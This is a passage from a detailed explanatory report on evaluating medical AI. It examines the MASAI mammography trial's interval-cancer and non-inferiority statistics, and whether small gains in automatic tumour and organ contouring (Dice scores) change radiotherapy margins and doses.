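Many reports nevertheless announced a reduction. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported a 12 percent reduction, or 82 cancers against 93. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), a trade magazine, described "significant decreases". Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, reported the same 12 percent but included a table that gives the p-value as 0.41. By contrast, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper,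 correctly calls the reduction non-significant.

The trial's best single estimate is a 12 percent reduction. That could be right, but it comes from a difference of 11 cancers among 106,000 women. If the true reduction is 12 percent, a trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80 percent chance of showing it.

Lund University also reported fewer invasive, large and aggressive interval cancers. The largest difference, 43 versus 59 aggressive cancers, has a p-value of roughly 0.1. The three categories overlap, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence. Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive only.

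The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it isn't evidence of fewer interval cancers, because sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found. Screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, which had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Even with 93 interval cancers, the same number as the control group, the AI group's sensitivity would have been about 78 percent.

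Because the trial assigned women at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. The extra cancers in the AI group must be mostly ones found earlier, which may help the women, and ones that would never have caused harm, whose detection can't help them (overdiagnosis). Lång and colleagues raised this concern themselves when the interim analysis found 60 in situ cancers (ones that haven't spread into surrounding tissue) in the AI group and 38 in the other. The European position paper describes the extra detections as a benefit, because most of the cancers were small and invasive. Sánchez is more cautious and notes that none of the trial's three analyses had overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer as an endpoint. The next screening round should help separate the two kinds of cancer, because those that AI merely found earlier should then be missing from the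 AI group's count.

### Was 20 percent the right statistical margin?

Lång and colleagues justify the 20 percent margin in half a sentence, citing the "interplay of screen-reading workload and the number of interval cancers". That is, they would accept some extra interval cancers in return for fewer readings.

The trade-off is easier to judge in absolute numbers. Twenty percent of 1.76 per 1,000 is about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women, or about 14 among the 40,000 women in the AI group of the interim analysis. Lång and colleagues estimate that the reduced reading for the same women saved one radiologist 4.6 months of work, though they assumed a rate of 50 examinations an hour and did not measure the time. People would disagree about whether to accept 14 later diagnoses for 4.6 months of a scarce specialist's time. The one-line justification doesn't mention the women invited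 to screening, who have a stake in that choice.

The trial also met the non-inferiority margin only narrowly. With so few interval cancers, the ratio's upper confidence limit is about 1.35 times the observed ratio, so the observed ratio had to be 0.89 or lower for the limit to stay below 1.2. By the standard formula, 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82 would have put the limit above 1.2. If the two ways of reading were truly equal, a trial with this many interval cancers would have shown non-inferiority less than a quarter of the time. Lång and colleagues had planned for a chance of at least 80 percent. With equal methods, that would have taken about 470 interval cancers in each group, or more than half a million women in total.

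A stricter statistical margin would therefore have been impractical. That explains the choice of 20 percent, but it doesn't mean a 20 percent increase would be harmless. The data don't rule out an 18 percent increase, which would be bad for a screening programme.

In breast screening, where nearly all the women are healthy, a non-inferiority margin that looks small can allow many extra false alarms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) compares Google's mammography AI with the first radiologist to read each image, on 115,973 mammograms from the British health service. The margin was 5 percent. The AI's specificity was 94.3 percent against the radiologist's 95.2 percent, which was non-inferior (p < 0.001). A 5 percent drop would have meant about 50 extra false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women, on top of the 48 that the radiologist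 raised.

Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast imaging specialist in Barcelona quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), accepts MASAI's 12 percent as a clinically relevant improvement. But he points out that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. Nobody knows whether the ratio would stay below 1.2 under other conditions.

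### Why equal accuracy can be a gain

MASAI gives a fairly good reason to use AI even if it prevents no interval cancers. A programme that finds at least as many cancers with 44 percent fewer readings can screen more women or free its radiologists for difficult cases. Miranda Gómez calls the reduction in workload highly relevant because of the shortage of breast radiologists. Such savings are why non-inferiority is often the right claim to test for AI, in contouring as well as screening.

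But the saving has to be real and large enough to justify the possible loss. The research team is still analysing MASAI's cost-effectiveness, but Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce the system.

How much loss is acceptable depends on how much work the AI saves. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 systematic review, summarizes ScreenTrustCAD, which compared several ways of reading the same mammograms. One radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (interval 1.00 to 1.09), and AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). Both were non-inferior. AI alone would save far more reading time, but it might find up to 7 percent fewer cancers than two radiologists.

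Small permitted losses can also accumulate. Suppose a screening programme replaces double reading with an AI system that is non-inferior within a 20 percent margin, then replaces that system with a cheaper one tested against it in the same way, and then replaces that one the same way. Every system could pass its test, yet the interval cancer rate could reach 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73 times the original. To prevent this, researchers would have to compare every new system with double reading or keep a running total of the permitted losses.

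## Tumour boundaries and the margins of radiotherapy

Mendrik and Aylward say that a slightly better tumour outline may not allow a smaller treatment margin. Whether they are right depends on why radiotherapists irradiate tissue around the tumour and how they decide how much to irradiate.

### From the visible tumour to the irradiated volume

Radiotherapists start from the outline of the tumour and enlarge it twice. The gross tumour volume (GTV) is the tumour visible on a scan. The clinical target volume (CTV) adds nearby tissue that may contain tumour cells too sparse to show up. The planning target volume (PTV) adds a margin for positioning errors, because patients never lie in exactly the same position twice, organs move, and staff can't align scans perfectly. Radiotherapists aim to give the prescribed dose to the whole PTV, so that the CTV still gets it when the patient is a few millimetres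 out of place.

Glioblastoma, the most common malignant tumour that starts in the brain, is a good test case because it spreads widely and its treatment margin is well documented. The current European recommendations are in *ESTRO-EANO guideline on target delineation and radiotherapy details for glioblastoma* (Niyazi, Andratschke and colleagues, 2023). The last column of this table applies them to a spherical tumour with a radius of 20 mm, as in the running example.

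| Volume | What it allows for | Enlargement | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTV | Visible tumour and the cavity left by surgery | None | 34 cm³ |
| CTV | Unseen spread | 15 mm | 180 cm³ |
| PTV | Errors in positioning, scan alignment and beam delivery | 3 mm | 230 cm³ |

The treatment margin is 18 mm in total, and the contour that a program draws encloses only about 15 percent of the volume that the beam treats. (The real volumes are somewhat smaller, because doctors cut the CTV back where the tumour can't easily spread, such as at the skull.)

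Much of the rest is working brain. *A Comparative Study of Five Target Volume Definitions for Radiotherapy* links larger treatment fields to tissue death and cognitive impairment, which is a good reason to want a smaller treatment margin.

### Van Herk's recipe

Departments often use a formula to work out the enlargement from CTV to PTV. The best known comes from Van Herk (2000), in *The probability of correct target dosage*:

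$$E = 2.5\,S + 0.7\,s$$

$E$ is the enlargement, $S$ is the standard deviation of the systematic errors and $s$ is that of the random errors. A systematic error is the same in every session, while a random error changes from day to day. Contouring errors are systematic because the doctor outlines the tumour once and the department uses that outline throughout the treatment, usually 30 sessions for glioblastoma. If the contour is 2 mm short on the left, the beam is 2 mm short there in every session. If the patient lies 2 mm too far left on Monday, the error will probably be different on Tuesday, so random errors only blur the edge of the dose. Systematic errors therefore count more than three times as much as random errors in the formula.

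The 2.5 comes from the geometry of shifts in three dimensions. If the systematic error has a standard deviation of $S$ in each direction, the combined shift is shorter than 2.5 $S$ for 90 percent of patients.

The 0.7 is an approximation. The dose at the edge of a beam falls off gradually even when nothing moves, and Van Herk describes this fall-off by a standard deviation of 3.2 mm. The full term for random errors is

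$$1.64\sqrt{s^2 + 3.2^2} - 1.64 \times 3.2$$

The 1.64 is the number of standard deviations from the middle of the blurred edge, where the dose is half its full value, to the point where it reaches 95 percent. Random errors widen the blur and move the 95 percent point inward by the distance the term gives. For an $s$ of 3 mm, the full term is 1.9 mm and the approximation is 2.1 mm.

The recipe therefore guarantees that in 90 percent of patients every part of the CTV gets at least 95 percent of the prescribed dose. Both percentages are choices. Van Herk calls the result a lower limit for safe treatment because it leaves out rotations and changes in the target's shape. The conference abstract *Radiobiologically motivated margin prescriptions* criticizes the reliance on the minimum dose as an imprecise and biased stand-in for tumour control.

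### What a better contour saves

Suppose that a tumour's contouring error has a standard deviation of 2.0 mm, the systematic errors in positioning and organ motion are 1.5 mm each, and the random error is 2.0 mm. These values are invented, but contouring is often the largest error. *From Vision to Context* (Kombat, Grimbergen and colleagues, 2026), a review of programs that outline radiotherapy targets, reports that disagreement between experts exceeds the uncertainty from positioning and from organ motion.

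Independent errors partly cancel, so their squares add up, not the errors themselves (statisticians say that they add in quadrature):

$$S = \sqrt{2.0^2 + 1.5^2 + 1.5^2} = 2.92 \text{ mm} \qquad E = 2.5 \times 2.92 + 0.7 \times 2.0 = 8.7 \text{ mm}$$

Suppose the hospital switches to the newer of the two invented programs, whose boundaries are 0.13 mm closer to the expert's, and the contouring error falls from 2.0 to 1.87 mm. The enlargement then falls to 8.5 mm. A much better program that halved the contouring error to 1.0 mm would reduce the enlargement to 7.3 mm.

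Van Herk's recipe has competitors. *4DCT and CBCT based PTV margin in Stereotactic Body Radiotherapy*, a study of lung tumours, lists several, which promise slightly different things about the dose. Here are the enlargements they give for the same errors:

| Recipe | Contouring error 2.0 mm | 1.87 mm | 1.0 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 S + 0.7 s | 8.7 mm | 8.5 mm | 7.3 mm |
| 2.5 S + the full term for random errors | 8.2 mm | 8.0 mm | 6.8 mm |
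| 2 S + 0.7 s | 7.2 mm | 7.1 mm | 6.1 mm |
| S + √(s² + S²) | 6.5 mm | 6.3 mm | 5.4 mm |

The choice of recipe changes the margin by up to 2.2 mm, ten times as much as the newer program does. The measurements that go into the recipe aren't precise enough to establish such a small gain either. If the department had underestimated its positioning error by 0.2 mm, correcting the mistake would add 0.3 mm to the margin, more than the newer program saves.

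Departments also tend to work in whole millimetres. One that rounds up for safety would use 9 mm with either program. One that rounds to the nearest millimetre would go from 9 mm to 8 mm, but only because the unrounded values, 8.69 and 8.47, happen to fall on either side of 8.5. For a CTV with a radius of 20 mm, the smaller unrounded margin reduces the volume to be irradiated by about 2 cm³ out of 99 cm³.

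Halving the contouring error, by contrast, reduces the enlargement by 1.4 mm, or about 14 of the 99 cm³, and a department could reasonably act on that. Perfect contours would still leave an enlargement of 6.7 mm, because patients and organs would move as much as before. Because the errors add in quadrature, further improvements also bring less and less. Cutting the contouring error by 0.13 mm reduces the enlargement by about 0.22 mm when the error starts at 2.0 mm, but by only about 0.13 mm when it starts at 1.0 mm.

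These calculations overstate the newer program's benefit because the 0.13 mm improvement is measured against the contours of the expert who drew the reference, and that expert's own errors are still part of $S$. A smaller effect works in the opposite direction, because 0.13 mm is the reduction in the average distance. If the errors follow a bell curve, the standard deviation falls by 0.17 mm, which makes little difference to the result.

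A better argument for the small gain is that the department could keep the enlargement at 8.7 mm and use the more accurate contours to protect more patients. By the reasoning behind Van Herk's recipe, the share of patients whose whole CTV gets at least 95 percent of the dose would rise from 90 to 91.6 percent with the newer program, and to 97.8 percent if the contouring error were halved.

Preventing one or two recurrences per hundred patients would be worthwhile, but meeting this target in 1.6 more patients per hundred would prevent far fewer. A patient can miss the target because one small part of the CTV's outer edge gets 94 percent of the dose, and tumour cells there are usually sparse. The number of recurrences avoided cannot be calculated from the recipe.

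### Why the glioblastoma margin doesn't depend on the contour

In glioblastoma, a better contour has even less influence, because most of the treatment margin allows for spread that doesn't show on the scan. Making the outline 0.13 mm more accurate doesn't reduce the margin needed for that spread.

Niyazi and colleagues reduced the allowance for unseen spread from 20 mm in the previous European guideline to 15 mm, because studies that used 5 to 15 mm found similar survival and patterns of recurrence. One randomised trial with 50 patients found longer survival with smaller volumes (17 months against 12), but they give it little weight because the two groups differed in other ways. They did not cite contouring accuracy as a reason for the change. For the tumour in the running example, the change reduces the PTV from 333 to 230 cm³.

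The guideline's 3 mm margin for errors covers the alignment of CT with MRI, the thickness of the CT slices, the patient's position and the delivery of the beam, but not contouring. Under Van Herk's recipe, a contouring error with a standard deviation of 2.0 mm would need a 5 mm margin by itself. In practice, the 15 mm for unseen spread also covers mistakes in the outline. A department that follows the guideline would therefore use the same 3 mm whichever program drew the contour.

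The enlargement also makes two contours look more alike. If the older and newer programs' contours of the 20 mm tumour have Dice scores of 0.89 and 0.90, adding 18 mm all round raises the scores to about 0.942 and 0.947. The distances between the boundaries stay the same but are now smaller relative to the volume. This may help explain why, in *Evaluation of variability in target volume delineation for newly diagnosed glioblastoma*, Korean radiation oncologists showed moderate agreement on the GTV and substantial agreement on the CTV.

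Disagreements about the rules are much larger than the gap between the two programs. Some glioblastoma tissue doesn't take up contrast dye, and Niyazi and colleagues' panel could not agree how far to enlarge the volume around it, with suggestions ranging from 0 to 15 mm. *Location of Recurrences after Trimodality Treatment for Glioblastoma* reports that North American groups often also treat the swelling around the tumour, plus another 20 mm, in a first phase of treatment. The paper describes the optimal target volume as unknown.

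The allowance may well shrink further. Tang, Smits and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence distance analysis for clinical target volume optimization in glioblastoma*, studied 201 patients whose tumours came back after chemotherapy and radiotherapy. For each patient, they calculated how far the GTV would have to be enlarged to cover 80 percent of the recurrence. The median distance was 1.2 mm, and for 80 percent of patients the distance was 10.4 mm or less. They conclude that trials should test smaller allowances. *Reduced Clinical Target Volume Margins in Glioblastoma* describes a centre that already uses 10 to 14 mm for selected patients.

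These distances are weaker evidence for a smaller allowance than they seem. Every patient was treated with an allowance of 15 or 20 mm, which may be why so few tumours grew back in the outer part of it. Tang and colleagues also looked for features that would let doctors set the allowance for each patient, but the three they found explained only about 12 percent of the variation in distance. If trials support 10 mm, the 5 mm reduction will be nearly 40 times the newer program's gain of 0.13 mm.

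### The dose when a program draws the glioblastoma

Researchers can also check directly whether an automatic contour changes the dose. Agn, Munck af Rosenschöld and colleagues (2018), in *A Modality-Adaptive Method for Segmenting Brain Tumors and Organs-at-Risk*, did this for 70 glioblastoma patients treated in Copenhagen. Their program was much less accurate than today's best programs. With MRI scans alone, its mean Dice score for the tumour was 0.67 (median 0.74).

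Agn and colleagues took each patient's actual radiation plan, which the hospital had based on manual contours, and compared the dose inside the manual contour with the dose inside the automatic one. For each contour, they calculated the doses that at least 5, 50 and 95 percent of the volume received. In most patients these doses were nearly the same for both contours, which Agn and colleagues call unsurprising given the wide treatment margin. In four patients the dose to 95 percent of the volume differed clearly because the program had labelled small regions elsewhere in the brain as tumour.

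This supports the claim about small improvements, since even contours with a Dice score around 0.7 mostly lay within the fully irradiated region. But the test can detect a mistake only when the program includes too much. If a program leaves out half the tumour, the half it outlines still lies in the middle of the high-dose region, so the figures look excellent. In all four patients who stood out, the program had included too much.

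To find out what happens when a program misses part of a tumour, researchers would have to make a new plan from the automatic contour and measure the dose it would give to the expert's contour. Missing a layer 1.5 mm thick would be harmless in glioblastoma, because the layer lies well inside the 18 mm margin. A missed lump 2.5 cm across, which can give the same Dice score, could extend about 7 mm beyond the PTV, and the unseen spread around it would get even less dose.

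Pezzi, Morosato and colleagues (2024), in *Dosimetric comparison of the BNCT treatment planning performances*, compared doses for 16 glioblastoma patients in a simulation of boron neutron capture therapy, in which a drug carries boron into the tumour and a neutron beam then makes the boron release radiation there. The minimum dose to the tumour, measured as the dose that 98 percent of it received, depended on whether the expert or nnU-Net had drawn the contour.

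| Dice score | Patients | Change in minimum dose |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | 10 | 0.3 to 3.2 Gy |
| Above 0.8 | 6 | 0.2 Gy or less in five, 1.4 Gy in one |

The expert's contours gave minimum doses of about 11 to 27 Gy, so 0.2 Gy is a change of around 1 percent. The exception had a Dice score of 0.853, almost the same as the 0.851 of a patient whose dose changed by 0.2 Gy. In this small group, the Dice score separated poor contours from good ones but couldn't rank the good ones, and the invented programs' scores of 0.89 and 0.90 are both in the good range. Pezzi and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether even the larger differences matter clinically. They also note that the exact shape of the target is less critical for neutron capture than for other radiotherapy, so the results may not apply to other kinds.

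Most newer programs for outlining tumours have not had any such check. Kombat and colleagues reviewed 13 studies, published from 2023 to 2026, of programs that combine the scan with other guidance, such as a doctor's clicks or notes from the patient's record. None of the 13 measured the dose. One of the studies is a real version of the running example. On 32 patients with cervical cancer, adding text from treatment guidelines raised the Dice score for the target from 0.79 to 0.80 (p = 0.743). The average score across all the organs rose from 0.78 to 0.79, and this increase was statistically significant (p = 0.014). Without dose measurements, neither result shows whether anyone's treatment would improve.

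### Targets where the contour does affect the dose

In glioblastoma, the program outlines the visible tumour, and the 15 mm margin is added afterwards to form the clinical target volume (CTV). For many other cancers, the program has to draw the CTV itself, and the only margin outside it is the allowance for errors, which leaves much less margin to absorb contouring mistakes.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of auto-segmentation for EBRT planning structures using deep learning-based workflow*, tested a program on 75 patients with cervical cancer. Its clinical target volumes (CTVs) had a mean Dice score of 0.77. In the existing plans, 99.98 percent of the manual CTV received the full prescribed dose, but only 94.27 percent of the automatic CTV did (p < 0.001). They conclude that senior doctors still need to review the program's target contours.

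Wang and colleagues' conclusion is sensible, but the figures don't show that patients would have lost 5.7 percent of their coverage. Like Agn and colleagues, they placed the automatic contour on a plan made for the manual one, so the uncovered 5.7 percent is tissue that the program included and the doctors left out. A plan made from the program's contour would probably miss some tissue that the doctors included, but the study didn't measure how much.

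The Dice score was only weakly correlated with the loss of coverage (−0.25), but the scores varied little (standard deviation 0.03), which makes any relationship hard to see. The task is still difficult for more recent programs. *A prospective development and evaluation of a 2D convolutional neural network-based auto-segmentation* (2026) also reports 0.77 for cervical cancer, its best result for any target.

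Two breast cancer studies did make new plans from the automatic contours. Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Geometric and dosimetric evaluation of deep learning based auto‐segmentation*, planned treatment for 48 patients twice with the same settings, once from each set of targets. Patients whose automatic contours had lower Dice scores tended to have larger changes in how evenly the dose covered the PTV (a reported correlation of 0.73) and in its mean dose (0.64).

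So the geometry of the contour was correlated with the dose. But the contours in this study varied a lot in quality, with a mean Dice score of 0.83 for the whole PTV and 0.51 for one small group of lymph nodes. A correlation across such large errors doesn't imply that a difference of 0.01 in Dice score has a noticeable effect on the dose. The correlation with the minimum dose, on which Van Herk's recipe depends, was weak.

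The strongest evidence that target contours matter comes from van Acht, Ciobotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Automated deep learning segmentation and planning for left-sided breast radiotherapy*. At a Dutch hospital, they used one program to draw contours for 101 patients and another to make the plans. They then measured every plan against the doctor-approved contours, which are the right reference for finding missed tissue.

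| Plan | Patients meeting all six dose goals | Patients with modelled tumour control below 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the hospital approved | 88% | 1% |
| Automatic plan, unedited contours | 43% | 23% |
| Automatic plan, only the target contour edited | 60% | 0% |

Almost every dose measure differed significantly between the types of plan, but van Acht and colleagues judged only one difference clinically relevant. The goal was for 98 percent of the PTV to receive at least 38.05 Gy, and the dose it received averaged 37.4 Gy with unedited contours and 38.3 Gy with an edited target.

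Tumour control here is the probability, according to a mathematical model, that the radiation kills all the remaining cancer cells. For the typical patient, it was slightly higher with unedited contours than in the plan the hospital approved. The harm was confined to the 23 percent, and correcting the target contour fixed the problem in all of them. This harm occurred even though the median Dice score between the automatic and approved PTVs was 0.95, higher than that of either program in the running example.

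The size of the harm is uncertain. The average modelled control with unedited contours was 82 percent, so it must have averaged below 40 percent in the affected patients. A drop that large probably comes partly from the model, which assumes cancer cells are spread evenly through the breast. After surgery, an underdosed corner of the breast may contain none. Still, the study shows that contouring errors can matter a great deal for some patients when the treatment margin is narrow, here 5 mm. It also suggests that developers of a new program for this cancer should try to reduce the number of badly drawn targets before raising the average score.

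### When a millimetre counts

Stereotactic radiotherapy delivers one or a few very high doses to a small target, with a narrow margin to protect the surrounding tissue. Some centres have treated glioblastoma in a similar way. Niyazi and colleagues list an early trial of 30 patients, treated in five sessions, that allowed a margin of 5 mm for unseen spread and none for errors.

With a single session, random errors cannot average out, so they count as systematic. Suppose the target is a ball with a radius of 5 mm, the contouring error is 0.5 mm, and all the other errors together come to 0.4 mm. Van Herk's recipe gives a margin of 1.6 mm. Reducing the contouring error by 0.13 mm lowers the margin to 1.4 mm and the irradiated volume by about 10 percent, compared with 2 percent in the earlier example.

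However, on a target this small, a Dice gain of 0.01 corresponds to only about 0.03 mm, which would reduce the enlargement by 0.06 mm. A small gain in millimetres matters more in stereotactic treatment, but researchers have to show a larger Dice gain to claim it.

Protons, unlike the X-rays in ordinary radiotherapy, stop at a certain depth, and the dose drops steeply just beyond it. If the contour is 2 mm short on the far side of the tumour, the missed strip may get very little dose. But planners already allow several millimetres for uncertainty about where the protons will stop, so a gain of 0.13 mm is small in proton therapy too.

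Some planners want to replace fixed enlargements altogether. They simulate many combinations of errors and check how often the target still gets enough dose. *Towards consensus on practical probabilistic evaluation metrics for clinical decision making* (2026) proposes requiring a 90 percent probability that at least 99.95 percent of the CTV gets 95 percent of the prescribed dose. The researchers calibrated this rule on 20 patients with brain tumours.

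A rule like this doesn't involve rounding to whole millimetres, so even a small improvement in contouring could matter if the planners include contouring errors in the simulation. In the earlier example, 1.6 more patients in every hundred would meet the dose requirement. Researchers could then test whether those patients have fewer recurrences, which they can't learn from the Dice score alone.

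## Contours of healthy organs and the dose they receive

A radiation plan also has to protect the healthy organs near the tumour. In head and neck cancer, the beams pass close to the salivary glands, spinal cord and brainstem, and survivors may live with the damage for the rest of their lives. Hospitals can buy programs that outline these organs at risk, and researchers mostly judge them by Dice scores and boundary distances. A better score helps the patient only if it leads to a better plan or saves a meaningful amount of time.

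### Dose limits and the risk of complications

In planning software, an optimiser chooses the shape and strength of the beams, aiming to give the tumour its full dose while keeping the dose inside each organ's contour under a limit. The doctor then reads the dose inside the same contour to check that the plan meets the limit. A wrong contour can therefore produce a worse plan and also keep the doctor from noticing the problem.

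The kind of dose limit depends on how the organ fails. Damage at one point of the spinal cord can cause loss of function below it, so the cord's limit applies to the highest dose. A salivary gland can still make saliva after losing some of its tissue, so its limit applies to the mean dose. The brain examples below come from *The predictive value of segmentation metrics on dosimetry in organs at risk* (Poel, Rüfenacht and colleagues, 2021), and the head and neck examples come from *Divergent Clinical Equivalence Findings from DVH and NTCP Metrics* (Rashad, Karki and colleagues, 2024). Both are planning studies, and doses are in gray (Gy), the unit of radiation dose.

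| Organ | Limit | Damage to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the brainstem | 54 Gy to the hottest 1% | Tissue death |
| Optic nerves, and the chiasm where they cross | 55 Gy to the hottest 1% | Loss of sight |
| Hippocampus | 7.3 Gy to 40% of its volume | Memory problems |
| Spinal cord | 45 Gy at any point | Paralysis |
| Parotid gland | 26 Gy on average | Dry mouth |

Planners read all these values from a dose-volume histogram, a curve showing what share of the organ receives at least each dose. The hottest 1 percent of the brainstem is about a quarter of a cubic centimetre. The chiasm measures only 0.24 cm³ in Poel's patients, so its hottest 1 percent is about two 1 mm voxels, and a tiny change in the contour can change the dose read from the curve.

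A limit doesn't show how much worse 27 Gy is than 26. For that, researchers use models of complication risk. The one in Rashad's study first converts an uneven dose into the even dose that would do the same harm (the equivalent uniform dose, EUD):

$$\text{EUD} = \left(\sum_i v_i\,D_i^{1/n}\right)^{n} \qquad\qquad t = \frac{\text{EUD} - TD_{50}}{m \times TD_{50}}$$

Here $v_i$ is the share of the organ that receives dose $D_i$, and $n$ sets how much weight hot spots get. $TD_{50}$ is the dose at which half of patients develop the complication, and $m$ sets how gradually the risk rises with dose. The risk is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of $t$.

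Suppose half of an organ receives 10 Gy and the other half 42 Gy, so the mean dose is 26 Gy. With the parotid's $n$ of 0.70, the EUD is 28 Gy, close to the mean. With the spinal cord's $n$ of 0.05, it is 41 Gy, close to the maximum.

The modelled risk of dry mouth rises slowly at low doses and steeply near $TD_{50}$, which is 46 Gy for the parotid. Raising an even dose from 26 to 27 Gy increases the risk from 0.8 to 1.1 percent, while raising it from 40 to 41 Gy increases the risk from 23 to 27 percent.

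These risk estimates are rough. For the submandibular glands, which also make saliva, Rashad and colleagues used the parotid's values and also tried a $TD_{50}$ of 56 Gy. At 40 Gy, the higher $TD_{50}$ lowers the modelled risk from 23 to 6 percent.

### Reading one plan twice, or making a new plan

Some measures of a contour's effect on dose sound alike but quantify different things. In a hypothetical example, an expert's contour of a parotid gland is exactly right.

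| Plan made from | Mean dose inside the expert's contour | Mean dose inside the program's contour |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's contour | 25.0 Gy | 26.0 Gy |
| Program's contour | 25.8 Gy | 24.5 Gy |

If the hospital plans from the program's contour, the doctor will read a dose of 24.5 Gy, but the gland will receive 25.8 Gy, so the reading is 1.3 Gy too low. The harm to the patient is smaller. The gland would have received 25.0 Gy with the expert's contour, so using the program's contour adds 0.8 Gy.

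Researchers can find the 0.8 Gy only by re-optimising the plan with each contour and reading the dose from both plans inside the expert's contour. Agn and colleagues instead laid the program's contour over the existing plan for tumours. Doing that here gives 26.0 Gy against 25.0 Gy, but the 1.0 Gy difference is neither the error in the reading nor the harm to the patient.

### The parotid study of 2016

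In *The suitability of common metrics for assessing parotid and larynx autosegmentation accuracy*, Beasley, McWilliam and colleagues (2016) measured the error in the dose reading. Five clinicians each outlined the parotid glands and larynx of ten patients, and an algorithm merged their outlines into one reference contour for each organ. A commercial program of the time outlined the same organs, and the researchers made every treatment plan from the program's contours.

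The program's mean Dice score for the parotid was 0.77, which Beasley and colleagues say is generally considered acceptable. Yet the mean dose inside the program's contour fell outside the range from the five clinicians' contours for 16 of the 20 parotid glands and nine of the ten larynxes. On average, the program's contour gave a dose 4.8 percent too low for the parotid and 8.4 percent too low for the larynx.

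The 16 of 20 result is weaker evidence against the program than it appears, because the optimiser had tried to lower the dose only inside the program's contour. A plan made from one clinician's contour would probably also show a lower dose inside that contour than inside the others. An error of 4.8 percent at the 26 Gy limit is also only about 1.2 Gy. One gland had an error of 43 percent because it received so little radiation, with readings of 5.1 and 3.8 Gy, both far below the limit.

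The study's more lasting finding is which scores correlate with the dose error. For the parotid, the correlation was −0.35 for the Dice score (not significant), 0.69 for the mean boundary distance and 0.82 for the distance between the centres of the two contours. With only 20 glands, the one at 43 percent may account for much of the 0.82. For the larynx, the distance between centres did not correlate significantly with the dose error.

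### Brain organs: 480 contours and new plans

Poel and colleagues measured the effect on the real organ, which takes much more work. They chose 12 glioblastoma patients from 100 so that the group ranged from easy to very hard to plan. For each patient they had reference contours of eight organs (the brainstem, the chiasm, and both eyes, optic nerves and hippocampi) and five alternative sets. Two doctors drew one set each, the researchers distorted the reference to make two more, and a neural network drew the last. They chose a fairly basic network to get a wide range of contour quality.

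They then re-optimised the plan for each alternative set, with all other settings unchanged, and read the dose inside the reference contours.

| Source of the contours | Median Dice score | Median change in mean dose | Median change in dose to the hottest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two doctors | 0.83 | 0.25 Gy | 0.40 Gy |
| Deliberate distortion | 0.68 | 0.30 Gy | 0.50 Gy |
| Neural network | 0.70 | 0.40 Gy | 0.75 Gy |

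The doctors' contours had a Dice score 0.15 higher than the distorted ones, 15 times the gap in the running example. The median change in mean dose differed by 0.05 Gy between the two groups. Across all 480 contours, the correlation between the Dice score and the change in dose was −0.11 for the mean dose and −0.14 for the hottest 1 percent. None of the 22 other scores did much better, and the highest correlation was about 0.2, which accounts for 4 percent of the variation. Surface Dice, which has a tolerance built in, had correlations of 0.08 for the mean dose and 0.01 for the hottest 1 percent.

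Some of this weakness comes from the design. Poel and colleagues replaced the contours of all eight organs at once, so a bad brainstem contour could change the dose to the chiasm, and they acknowledge that they didn't account for this. An optimiser can also produce a slightly different plan for reasons unrelated to the contour, which would hide a relationship when the typical dose change is only a quarter of a gray. But a hospital that buys a program also replaces all the contours at once, so the Dice score would be just as poor a guide to the dose change there.

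Only 79 of the 960 dose values (8 percent) changed by more than 2 Gy, and in 33 of those the organ received less radiation than before.

To find out what predicts a change in dose, Poel and colleagues placed artificial ball-shaped tumours and organs in one patient's scan. In one experiment, four wrong contours all had a Dice score of 0.66, yet the mean dose to the real organ differed by up to 7.7 Gy between contours, and the dose to its hottest 1 percent by up to 11.2 Gy. In another, they placed the same wrong contour at four positions around the tumour, all at the same distance from it. The organ's dose rose, fell or stayed the same depending on the position. Distance from the tumour had no consistent effect, but the direction of the error relative to the tumour seemed to matter a great deal. They draw no firm conclusions from such artificial cases, but the geometry of dose explains why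 direction should matter.

### Why geometry and dose come apart

Suppose the dose falls steadily across a parotid gland, by 1 Gy for every millimetre further from the tumour. The mean dose inside any contour is then simply the dose at the contour's centre. Treat the gland as a ball with a radius of 18 mm (about 24 cm³) that receives 26 Gy on average and 44 Gy at the edge nearest the tumour. These four wrong contours all have a Dice score of about 0.83:

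| Error in the contour | Mean dose reading | Highest dose reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm too small all round | 26.0 Gy | 42.0 Gy |
| Shifted 4.2 mm sideways | 26.0 Gy | 44.0 Gy |
| Shifted 4.2 mm away from the tumour | 21.8 Gy | 39.8 Gy |
| Shifted 4.2 mm towards the tumour | 30.2 Gy | 48.2 Gy |

This is probably why the distance between centres did well for the parotid, which often lies beside the target, where the dose falls in one direction. Beasley and colleagues suggest the same reason, and add that the larynx often lies among several dose gradients, so a shift can leave its mean dose unchanged. The table also shows that the kind of dose limit matters, because a contour that is evenly too small gives the right mean dose but the wrong maximum.

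Where the dose is nearly uniform, none of the four errors would change either reading. An organ far from the beams can have a very inaccurate contour without harming the patient.

The direction of a contour error also matters when the plan is re-optimised. If a contour leaves out the strip of the organ nearest the tumour, the plan is not optimised to spare that strip. If the contour extends too far towards the tumour, the optimiser spares more tissue than it needs to, so the organ may receive less dose and the tumour may lose some coverage. Organ contours can also overlap the target. In *Evaluation of a prostate SBRT planning workflow using auto‐segmentation and knowledge‐based planning*, a commercial program's bladder contour overlapped the doctors' prostate contour in all 20 patients, and its rectum contour did so in 15. The researchers had to remove the overlap before planning, since the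 same tissue can't be both irradiated and spared.

Organ size affects the Dice score more than it affects the dose. In Poel's study, the median Dice score was 0.67 for the optic chiasm and 0.85 for the much larger brainstem. The median change in dose to the hottest 1 percent of the organ was 0.4 Gy for the chiasm and 0.5 Gy for the brainstem.

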